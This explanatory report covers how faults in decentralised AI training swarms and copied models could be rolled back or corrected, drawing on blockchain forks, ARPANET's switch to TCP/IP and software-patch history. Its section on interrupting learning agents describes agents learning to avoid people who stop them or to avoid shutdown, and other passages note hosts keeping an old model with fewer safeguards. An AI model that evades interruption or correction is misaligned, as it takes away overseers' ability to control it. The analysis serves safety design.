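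Hardware errors can be harder to notice than a jump in the loss. A damaged chip may return wrong numbers without reporting an error, and the training program then saves them in the next checkpoint. The system in *SCOUT* (2026) repeats selected calculations to look for such errors. It tracks the newest checkpoint, a candidate it is still checking, and the last one that passed. Training resumes from the newest checkpoint if a machine was only slow, and from the last one that passed if corruption is confirmed. A checkpoint must pass more than one round of checks, because a fault could have damaged it after the check that would have caught it.

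In a swarm, the machine that introduced the error may belong to a stranger. *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) points out that when each machine holds one part of a model, it receives results only from the part before it. The machine has nothing to compare those results with, so it passes false ones on. The paper proposes having a second machine repeat the work.

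To roll back a fault in a model's behaviour, the developer has to find a checkpoint saved before the fault appeared. Suppose the developer of the office model has 1,000 checkpoints in order of age. Testers can give the middle one a set of files to tidy, discard the half of the list that cannot contain the first faulty checkpoint, and repeat. Ten rounds are enough, since halving 1,000 ten times leaves about one. But if the model deletes the wrong records in only one task out of 100, testers need about 300 tasks per checkpoint to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it happen at least once, so ten rounds take up to 3,000 tasks. This method also works only if the fault persisted once it had appeared. If the fault grew gradually from examples spread throughout the training data, there may be no checkpoint without it, and the developer would have to train it away or start again with different data.

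### Catching up and going back in a swarm

Swarms routinely restore individual machines, because machines keep leaving and joining. In the INTELLECT-1 run, a new participant downloaded the current state directly from an existing one, which took 30 to 60 minutes. The others could have kept training during the download, but *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* explains that they paused because participants that joined without a pause showed small jumps in loss.

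*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a way to avoid the pause. A group of chips that has fallen behind at step 100 fetches the state from step 99 and contributes a correction of zero to step 100. It then applies the same combined correction as the other groups, so it ends the step in the same state as they do.

Home connections were so slow that a checkpoint was usually out of date by the time a contributor to Pluralis-8B had downloaded it. Avraham and colleagues therefore had each new machine absorb the other machines' averaged weights for 400 steps without contributing its own. The machine then processed real training data for another 100 steps before contributing its weights to the average.

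Machines that only run a model can also repair their copies of it. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a system that sends these machines small files of changes as training continues elsewhere. Each machine applies the changes and checks the result against a digital fingerprint. If the two don't match, it discards its copy and downloads the nearest complete version. For a model with 7 billion weights, that download takes almost five minutes, compared with about two seconds for a file of changes.

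All of these methods bring a machine forward to the state that the others share, so if that state is faulty, every newcomer receives the fault. To go back, the participants must all load the same old checkpoint, but the catch-up software could then bring them forward again. In Pluralis-8B, the machine furthest along in training a part of the model set the current step for that part. If nine machines returned to step 10,000 and a tenth stayed at step 12,000, the software could treat the nine as out of date. Operators would need a way to start a new numbered run that ignores machines from the old one.

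A rollback also requires that somebody kept the old checkpoint. Pluralis kept the checkpoints for its own run, but a swarm without an organiser would have to store them on machines that may disappear. *Go With The Flow* (2025) called efficient checkpointing of this kind "an unexplored topic".

Swarms can sometimes recover from losing part of a model without a checkpoint. *All is Not Lost* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) replaces the lost part with a weighted average of the parts on either side and continues training. When 5 to 10 percent of the parts failed, this method reached a given quality sooner than ordinary checkpointing did. It works only for parts in the middle of the model, and it produces a new state rather than restoring an earlier one. If all the holders of a middle part erased it to stop a dangerous model, the remaining operators might be able to fill the gap this way and train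 the model until it worked well again.

### Four attempts at reversal

OpenAI was able to reverse its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, about four days after the full release, because it had kept the previous weights and could restore them on its own servers without anyone else's agreement. The new version had given people bad advice, but it had changed little in other companies' systems, and no outside ledger depended on which weights ChatGPT ran.

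Bitcoin's operators reversed a much more serious fault in August 2010. A bug let someone create about 184 billion bitcoins in one transaction, although the design allows only 21 million in total. Bitcoin's operators follow whichever valid chain of entries contains the most computing work, rather than relying on a vote among validators. Developers published corrected software within about five hours, and operators who installed it began a new chain from just before the faulty entry. The new chain overtook the old one within a day, after about 50 further batches of entries, and the 184 billion bitcoins disappeared. A bitcoin was worth less than ten cents at the time and few businesses accepted it, so hardly anyone had handed over something valuable in return for a payment that was erased.

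In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion of Ethereum's currency from the exchange Bybit, and some prominent figures in the industry called for a rollback. Ethereum's developers rejected the idea, and Tim Beiko of the Ethereum Foundation explained why. The thieves had tampered with the website Bybit's staff used to approve transfers, so the staff signed a transaction that was not what it appeared to be. The transaction was valid under Ethereum's rules, so the software had no faulty entry to reject. The thieves could also move the money immediately, whereas the funds in Ethereum's one famous reversal, in 2016, had been locked for weeks. Ethereum handles more than a million transactions a day, and rolling back even one day would have cancelled all of them without reversing the matching bank transfers and trades on other networks.

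Flow, a smaller blockchain, came closer to a rollback. On 27 December 2025 an attacker used a software flaw to counterfeit tokens and moved about $3.9 million out through bridges to other blockchains. Validators halted Flow, and the Flow Foundation proposed returning to a state from before the attack, which would have erased about six hours of transactions. Alex Smirnov, a co-founder of the bridge company deBridge, objected that nobody had coordinated this with the bridges. After the rollback, someone who had moved $1,000 from Flow to Ethereum during those hours would have had $1,000 on both blockchains, while someone who had moved it the other way would have had it on neither. The Foundation dropped the plan within days. It kept the legitimate transactions, restricted the accounts that had received counterfeit tokens, and began destroying those tokens.

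| Case | What a reversal would have undone | Links to other systems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Four days of one model version | Few that depended on the version | Reversed |
| Bitcoin, August 2010 | Less than a day of entries | Very few | Reversed |
| Ethereum after Bybit, February 2025 | Every transaction since the theft | Exchanges, bridges and lenders worldwide | Refused |
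| Flow, December 2025 | About six hours of entries | Bridges and exchanges | Abandoned for a narrower repair |

Delay mattered mostly because it gave a system more time to interact with others. Rolling back Flow would have undone fewer hours of activity than Bitcoin's rollback did, but in those hours money had moved to systems that would not be rolled back. Smirnov's objection is the same problem as machines A and B, because restoring Flow and not Ethereum would have combined one copy from before a message with another from after it. An AI model that only answers questions, like GPT-4o, has fewer such connections. A network of agents that trade, book and pay is more like Flow, and its operators may have only minutes before they can no longer reverse it cleanly.

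### Restoring an agent and undoing a payment

Suppose an office's agent saves its state at 10:00, pays a supplier's $500 invoice at 10:05 and crashes at 10:10. When the office restores the 10:00 checkpoint, the agent's task list shows the invoice as unpaid, so the agent pays the $500 again even though the restoration worked perfectly.

*Safe to Resume?* (2026) treats this as a security problem and describes a search for such failures in records of realistic agent runs. Three kinds of event after a checkpoint can cause them. The agent may have had a lasting effect outside the restored part of the system, as with the payment. Something outside may have changed, for example if, at 10:07, the office withdrew the agent's permission to pay. Or the agent may repeat a step whose result varies, for example by choosing a different supplier the second time.

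A bank can prevent the double payment by refusing a second payment with the same reference number. The number has to come from the invoice, because a restarted agent might make up a new one. If the first payment was a mistake, somebody still has to get the money back.

*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses a similar problem in databases. It considers long jobs made up of several smaller transactions, each of which takes effect as soon as it finishes. For each transaction, the designer writes a compensating transaction that cancels its effect. If a job fails partway, the system runs the compensating transactions for the completed steps in reverse order. For the office, the steps might be to order goods, pay for them and enter them in the accounts. If the job then failed, the system would correct the accounts, request a refund and cancel the order.

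Compensation does not return the world to how it was. If the supplier keeps a $20 cancellation fee, the office ends up with $480 and the accounts show a payment and a refund. Other people may also have acted before the refund, since everyone could see the payment as soon as it was made. The method suits a system with many operators because it leaves their other work alone, much as Flow's narrower repair did. But somebody has to design each compensating step in advance, and some actions, such as publishing a secret, have no compensating step.

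Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose building rollbacks into the services that agents use, much as banks can void fraudulent payments. The bank, unlike the agent's operator, can reach the recipient's account, so it can reverse a payment even if the agent has crashed or is working against its user. Such a service would need rules about who may request a reversal and how long after the transaction they may do so. Without them, a buyer could accept the goods and then blame a faulty agent to get the money back. Users might also supervise their agents less carefully if they expected the bank to reverse every mistake.

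A reversal gets harder once the recipient spends the money. If the supplier's agent uses the $500 to buy materials within seconds, the bank has to take $500 from the supplier's other funds or pursue the next seller. A short delay would avoid much of this. For instance, the bank could hold agents' payments above $1,000 for an hour, so that a halt within the hour would stop all of them. Honest users would have to wait too, which would rule out some of the fast trading between agents that makes them attractive.

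### Interrupting agents that are still learning

Interrupting a system that learns from experience can change it. Suppose a warehouse robot trained through reinforcement learning earns points for useful work. If people repeatedly stop it near a staircase, it earns less there and may learn to avoid the staircase or the people who stop it. Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied how to prevent this with one agent. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) extended the problem to several agents, where each can also learn from the interruptions of others.

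The definition by El Mhamdi and colleagues requires that interruptions still let the agents try every action in every situation often enough to learn about it, and that the way agents update their estimates does not depend on how often people interrupt them. They proved that certain common learning methods can satisfy this definition if each agent sees what all the others do. The same conditions are not enough if each agent sees only its own actions.

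Suppose two robots each earn 10 points when they enter a corridor together, and a robot that enters alone earns nothing. Robot 2 normally enters half the time, so if robot 1 can't see robot 2, it learns that entering is worth 5 points on average. If people start stopping robot 2 so that it enters only one time in ten, the average falls to 1 point, and robot 1 learns to stay out of the corridor even though nobody interrupted it. If robot 1 can see robot 2, it keeps separate estimates of 10 points for entering with robot 2 and none for entering alone, and interruptions change how often each case occurs but not what it is worth.

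El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that discarding the experience gathered during interruptions is enough for agents that cannot see one another's actions, provided the agents can detect the interruptions. Robot 1 would ignore every attempt during which somebody stopped robot 2, so its estimate would stay at 5 points.

The proofs cover simplified settings with a fixed list of situations and actions. They show how to keep agents from learning to avoid interruptions as a result of being interrupted, but this does not protect against a model that already tries to avoid shutdown for some other reason. They also require each operator to signal every interruption to the other operators' agents as it happens, and independent operators do not now exchange this information. If one operator kept its interruptions private, the other operators' agents would go on learning from them.

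## Whether every operator will accept a corrected version

When a system has no owner, nobody can install new software on all of its machines. Developers publish a corrected version, and each operator decides whether and when to install it. Some will still be running the old version after others have switched, so it matters whether the two versions can work together and what happens to operators who never update.

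### Setting a date

The ARPANET, a US military research network that grew into the internet, replaced its communication protocol, NCP, because NCP was inadequate for linking different kinds of network. *NCP/TCP transition plan* (Postel, 1981) set a deadline of 1 January 1983 for the network's computers to switch to TCP/IP, the protocols that the internet still uses. Until then, relay computers that ran both protocols would pass mail, files and remote logins between old and new machines.

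Vint Cerf, who helped design TCP/IP, spent years before the deadline getting programmers to write versions of it for different computers. Cerf (2009) recalls in *NCP to TCP/IP Transition* that the network's managers also blocked NCP twice during 1982 to show that they could. A notice in *Arpanet Protocol Thread* (1982) warned users of a 48-hour test starting on 13 December.

Westine, Smallberg and Postel (1983), in *Summary of Smallberg surveys*, counted how many of roughly 315 computers accepted a remote login over TCP/IP. The share rose from 26 percent on 7 December to only 30 percent on 28 December, then to 48 percent on 4 January and 56 percent in late February. The highest share they expected was 89 percent, because some computers did not offer such services. The tests and warnings had little visible effect, but the deadline brought in 56 more computers within a week. Some of their operators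 may have had TCP/IP ready and waited for the date.

In *Question*, Malis (2020) describes enforcing the switch with a filter he had written to block NCP. He spent New Year's Day turning it on for one computer after another and taking calls from unhappy site managers. DARPA, the defence research agency that had sponsored the network, let some sites keep NCP for a while. The conversion was complete by June, according to another message in *Question*, which was months late despite the filter and five years of preparation. The filter was possible only because one organisation ran the machines that carried everybody's traffic.

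### Changes that old software accepts or rejects

Nobody has that kind of control over Bitcoin. Its operators, called miners, use large amounts of computing power to add batches of entries, known as blocks. They can run any software they like, so developers have to consider how the old version will handle blocks made under the new rules.

Suppose the rules allow blocks of up to 1 megabyte. If a new version lowers the limit to half a megabyte, old software still accepts the smaller blocks, and the change is called a soft fork. Raising the limit to 2 megabytes is a hard fork, because old software rejects the first larger block and every block built on it. An operator who ignores a hard fork ends up on a separate chain, as Jameson (2016) warned Ethereum's users in *FAQ* before a hard fork that October.

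The order of updates matters too. *Warning* (Gronager, 2013) advises miners to update first when a new version rejects more blocks, and last when it rejects fewer. In the example, most miners should adopt the half-megabyte limit before anyone relies on it, but they should not produce 2-megabyte blocks until other operators can accept them.

### One activation, step by step

Developers need some way to tell when enough miners have updated. Wuille, Todd and colleagues (2015), in *Version bits with timeout and delay*, set out a procedure for soft forks that is usually called BIP 9. Miners who are ready mark each block they produce, and everyone's software counts the marks over periods of 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks. Bitcoin first used the procedure in 2016, for a rule that lets people delay a payment until a set time after an earlier one:

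1. Developers published the new software. It assigned the change a mark, a start date of 1 May 2016 and a deadline one year later.
2. After the start date, the software counted the marked blocks at the end of each period. The change needed 1,916 out of 2,016, or 95 percent.
3. In June the count passed 1,916, which locked the change in. The software then waited for one more full period, so the remaining operators had about two weeks to update.
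4. On 4 July, at block 419,328, updated software began to reject blocks that broke the new rule.

If the deadline had passed before miners locked in the change, the software would have dropped it. Operators who had not updated could keep running the old version. BIP 9 recommends that software display a prominent warning to its operator when miners lock in a change the software does not recognise.

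The threshold gives a small minority a veto, because 101 unmarked blocks are enough to delay a change for another period. The result also depends partly on chance. If miners with 96 percent of the computing power mark their blocks, the count reaches the threshold in about 99 percent of periods. With 94 percent, it does so in only 2 or 3 percent of periods, but the change has a roughly even chance of passing at some point in the 26 periods of a year.

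Miners used this veto in 2016 and 2017 against SegWit, a change that made room for more transactions. Support stayed below half for months, until some users threatened to reject blocks not marked in support. *Version bits with lock-in by height* describes a procedure that can build in a similar threat by making marking compulsory in the last period before the deadline. Compulsory marking removes the veto but risks a split if some miners still refuse. SegWit took effect in August 2017, three weeks after opponents left to start a separate currency, Bitcoin Cash.

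Marking a block to show support for a change also doesn't prove that a miner will enforce it. In July 2015, just after 95 percent of recent blocks had carried marks supporting another change, miners with about half of the mining power were not checking blocks fully. Miners added six blocks to an invalid chain before they noticed.

| Method | What happens to an operator who does nothing | Who can delay the change |
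|---|---|---|
| Enforced date (ARPANET, 1983) | Loses its connection | Whoever controls the network |
| Soft fork | Stays on the shared chain but does not check the new rule | Miners with most of the computing power |
| Soft fork with a 95 percent threshold (BIP 9) | The same, with a warning | Miners with just over 5 percent |
| Hard fork | Stays on the old chain | Nobody, but any group can keep the old chain going |

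### The DAO fork

Ethereum's hard fork of July 2016 reversed a theft from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum and held about $150 million. Investors bought its tokens with ether, Ethereum's currency, and voted on which projects to support. On 17 June an attacker took about $50 million by exploiting how the program handled withdrawals. The DAO paid investors before reducing their balances, so the attacker could have a second program repeat a withdrawal request each time a payment arrived, while the balance was still unchanged.

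The theft broke none of Ethereum's own rules. *Stick a fork in it*, by Kiffer, Levin and Mislove, points out that the flaw was in The DAO's program, which Ethereum had processed correctly. The program also prevented the attacker from moving the money until 27 July, according to cryptonewz (2016), so Ethereum's operators had 40 days to respond.

Developers first considered freezing the money through a soft fork, in which miners would refuse to process transactions from the accounts that held it. On 24 June, Szilágyi (2016) asked for opinions on this plan in *DAO Wars*. The developers abandoned it because attackers could have used it to overload the network, which left a hard fork as the main option.

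Wilcke (15 July 2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork* that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor anyone else could decide alone whether to fork. Owners of ether would vote through the website Carbonvote, with one vote for each ether they held. The result would not be binding, but it would set the default in Geth, the foundation's Ethereum software. An operator who installed the update and changed nothing would follow the majority of votes.

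*A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022) reports that more than 85 percent of the votes supported the fork. But *Blockchain Governance Considerations* (Buterin, 2017) puts turnout at 4.5 percent, so the owners of only about 4 percent of all ether voted for it. Kathleen Breitman of Tezos, a competing blockchain, complained in Bitcoin Magazine's *Why Ethereum’s Hard Fork Will Cause Problems in the Coming Year* that voting closed in less than 24 hours and that several people at the foundation owned DAO tokens. She had a product to promote, since Tezos builds voting into its blockchain, but the low turnout supports her criticism of the vote.

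Miners had their own polls. The operator of two mining pools, dr_pra, announced one in *DAO hard-fork voting on ethpool & ethermine*. Mining pools are groups of miners who combine their computing power. Votes would count in proportion to computing power, and the majority would decide for the whole pool, however few miners voted. In *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote*, the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd worried about the developers' influence. He argued that developers cannot force anyone to run their software, but can strongly influence the choice when people have no good way to coordinate.

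The fork took effect on 20 July at block 1,920,000. It moved about 12 million ether from The DAO and related accounts into a program that gave investors 1 ether for every 100 DAO tokens. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, reported the same day that about 85 percent of miners had followed the fork and that investors had already recovered 4.5 million ether. Detrio (2017), in *Hardfork Meta*, stresses that Ethereum's general rules stayed the same. The new software made a one-time exception to them and required a marker in the first ten blocks to distinguish the new chain from the old one.

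### The minority that stayed

Some operators thought that nobody should reverse a transaction that had followed the rules. The updated software included a setting that let them opt out, and they kept the old chain going under the name Ethereum Classic. Kiffer and colleagues found that it immediately lost about 90 percent of its machines. Ethereum adjusts the difficulty of mining so that a new block appears about every 14 seconds, but the adjustment is gradual. With so few miners left, the average wait for a block on the old chain rose to more than 20 minutes and took two days to return to normal.

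Some miners then seem to have returned to Ethereum Classic. Over the next two weeks, mining became harder there and easier on Ethereum by similar amounts. Ethereum Classic's coins had a market price, and mining a smaller chain can pay as well as mining a large one. If its coins are worth a tenth as much but take a tenth of the work to earn, a miner makes the same money for the same work. Kiffer and colleagues found that the returns from mining the two chains were almost identical over the following months.

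The foundation put its resources into the new chain, but Buterin (2016) wrote in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that it had never opposed other blockchains based on Ethereum's code. Ethereum Classic was still running in 2022, though Axios (2022) described it as doing poorly compared with Ethereum. Ethereum's users also became less willing to repeat the intervention. The Defiant reported that 63 percent of almost 14,600 respondents to a 2019 poll said such an intervention was never acceptable.

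### Why Bitcoin reunited in 2013

Bitcoin had split by accident three years earlier. On 11 March 2013 a miner running the new version 0.8 produced a block that many machines with older versions rejected, because their database could not handle so many changes at once. In *March 2013 Chain Fork Post-Mortem*, Andresen (2013) estimates that about 60 percent of the mining power was on the chain that included the block.

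When the Bitcoin network split in 2013, the developers asked miners to go back to version 0.7, even though a warning in the older versions suggested upgrading. Princeton CITP's *Analyzing the 2013 Bitcoin fork* uses the developers' chat log to explain why. Version 0.8 accepted both chains and would follow whichever contained more work, while older versions would never accept the new chain, which contained the troublesome block. If enough miners went back to 0.7, the old chain would overtake the new one, and machines running 0.8 would switch to it automatically. If the new chain stayed ahead, the split would last until every miner on an old version upgraded or gave up.

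The developers agreed to return to version 0.7 about 40 minutes after they recognised the split. BTC Guild, a pool with 20 to 30 percent of the mining power, offered to switch back, which would give the old chain a majority. If its share was 25 percent, its switch cut the new chain's support from 60 to 35 percent. BTC Guild and another pool, Slush, both gave up the income from the blocks they had added to the new chain. A few developers also had a key for sending alerts to every Bitcoin machine, and they used it to tell miners to stop using version 0.8. The split lasted 24 blocks, or about six hours, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Network Shaken by Blockchain Fork* (2013).

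The old version prevailed only temporarily. Developers released version 0.8.1, which avoided such blocks for two months. CoinDesk's *Today is D-day for bitcoin miner upgrades* (2013) reminded operators of the 15 May deadline to upgrade. On 16 August the main chain accepted a block that cut off the machines that still lacked a fix, but this did not produce a rival currency.

The main difference between 2013 and 2016 was what the operators wanted. Nobody in 2013 wanted two Bitcoins, and each miner did best by choosing the same chain as everyone else. Buterin's 2017 essay compares a vote or an announcement in such a situation to a flag that people follow because they expect others to follow it. BTC Guild's switch worked like this, because other miners could tell from it which chain would win. The supporters of Ethereum Classic knew in July 2016 that 85 percent of miners had accepted the change,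 but they stayed on the original chain because they objected to the change itself.

The software also made reunion easier in 2013, since version 0.8 could rejoin the old chain without help. In 2016 neither side's software would accept the other's chain, however much work it contained. Such incompatibility is not enough on its own to create a lasting rival chain. Kiffer and colleagues describe another Ethereum hard fork, in November 2016, that made certain operations more expensive to prevent attacks. Few people objected, and the old branch ended after 86 blocks.

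Bitcoin also benefited from having a few large pools. Princeton CITP suggests that thousands of small miners might each have waited for others to go first, and that a delay of even a few hours could have left no single pool able to control the decision. Hosts of a copied AI model are more like those small miners, and a host that switches first gives the others little reason to follow.

### Repairs to ordinary software

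Most software has no shared chain to keep together, but its operators can still be slow to accept a correction. ICANN, which coordinates internet names, planned to replace the cryptographic key at the root of the domain name system in October 2017. Many of the servers that look up names for users hold a copy of the public key and use it to check the answers they receive. After the switch, a server that knew only the old key would have rejected every answer, cutting its users off from most of the internet.

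About two weeks before the planned switch, ICANN saw new data suggesting that roughly one in twenty of the servers that reported their keys had only the old one, so it postponed the change by a year. The switch on 11 October 2018 caused serious trouble for only a few networks. Unlike the ARPANET's managers, ICANN could not exempt individual operators, so it had to choose between waiting for the slowest ones and cutting them off.

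Quickly withdrawing a bad version can still leave much of the damage in place. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers kept crashing on restart before they could download the correction. Staff had to start them in a special mode and delete a file by hand. Six days later CrowdStrike said more than 97 percent of its Windows installations were working again. The office that runs the faulty office model would have a similar problem if it relied on the model's own agent to install updates. Having a separate program replace the model would be safer.

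Operators have more reason to install a corrected version quickly when the fault threatens them directly. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, published emergency repairs for two critical flaws, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) reports that word of the flaws had leaked early, and that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) reported no known mass exploitation. Website owners had a reason to install the repairs that AI hosts lack when their model mainly harms other people.

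Operators also need to know that an update matters. In November 2020 Ethereum split briefly because some operators had skipped an update to Geth that they thought was minor. The developers had quietly included a repair to the rules for accepting blocks, according to CoinDesk. Keeping quiet about a flaw makes it harder for attackers to find, but gives operators less reason to install the fix quickly. A developer would face this dilemma if its model could help someone make a weapon, but the developer of the office model would have no need to hide the accidental deletion of records from attackers.

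### When a minority keeps the old model

Hosts of a copied model face very little pressure to switch to a corrected version. By contrast, a computer that still used NCP, the ARPANET's old protocol, after January 1983 lost contact with the rest of the network, and a miner who stays on an abandoned blockchain earns coins that nobody wants.

Operators in a swarm do face it, because they need one another's parts of the model in a matching version. In the earlier example of 320 machines, ten hold each of 32 stages. If each operator independently keeps the old version with a probability of 10 percent, the chance that the machines still running it cover all 32 stages is about one in a million. At 30 percent, the chance is about 40 percent. A small minority would therefore usually be unable to run the old model, unless its members had saved the missing stages beforehand. Buterin, in *Proof of Stake*,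 points out that fast coordination can also be abused. Ethereum's operators once agreed on and carried out a hard fork within six days to stop an attack. A swarm that could adopt a safety correction that fast could do the same with a version without safeguards.

A minority that keeps an old ledger does little harm to the majority. When Ethereum split in 2016, the main problem was that someone could copy a payment from one chain and repeat it on the other, which careful users could prevent. Ethereum's developers could therefore call the fork a success when 85 percent of miners had adopted it. But if 85 percent of a thousand hosts replaced a model that helps people attack power grids, 150 hosts would still offer it, and attackers would need only one.

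Some users will also prefer the old version. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, whose flattery it had corrected in April, from ChatGPT. Many users protested that GPT-4o was warmer or that they had grown attached to it, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

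OpenAI could make both decisions because it alone had the weights. If a thousand hosts had copies, users who disliked the new version could move to a host that kept the old one. Suppose a model has 10 million users and 1 percent of them would pay $20 a month for the old version. They would spend $24 million a year, enough to support 12 hosts that each earn $2 million. A correction that makes a model refuse more requests could have the same effect, because the people whose requests it refuses would be the most eager to keep the old version.

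Developers can reduce this resistance by making a correction as narrow as possible. If a new office model no longer deletes records but otherwise takes the same requests and gives similar answers, customers can carry on as before, much as users can after a soft fork. If the developer also changes the model's style or hardware requirements, some hosts will refuse the whole update for reasons unrelated to the fault. A narrow correction is not always possible, since retraining a model to fix one behaviour can change others.

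### Making an old version stop working

Ethereum's developers tried to stop people from staying on old versions indefinitely. From 2015 the software contained a "difficulty bomb", a formula that would make mining harder and harder until almost no new blocks were produced, so operators would have to install a new version to continue. Ethereum Classic's developers changed the formula, first delaying the bomb in January 2017 and then removing it in 2018. A host could likewise delay or remove an expiry date in the software that runs a model, because the host controls that software.

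An expiry date works better if somebody other than the operator enforces it. A chip that needs a renewable licence could enforce the date if future licences were tied to particular models. A swarm's gatekeeper could refuse to renew the credentials of machines running the old version, as long as the other machines still followed the gatekeeper's decisions. Neither method exists in a form that could retire a widely copied model today.

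Services that agents use, such as banks, email providers and software sites, could act sooner by announcing a date after which they would refuse agents running the faulty version. They could follow the ARPANET's example with short trial cut-offs and temporary exemptions. They would need a reliable way to identify the version, since a host could lie about it. This would work best on businesses whose agents need many outside accounts.

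Loss of support is slower but doesn't require anyone to agree. An old model becomes less attractive as better ones appear and the software around it stops getting fixes. Most of GPT-4o's users had stopped using it within six months of its return, although OpenAI had also made newer models the default. People who keep a model because it lacks a safeguard have less reason to switch, and they can keep an old computer running for as long as the model is useful.
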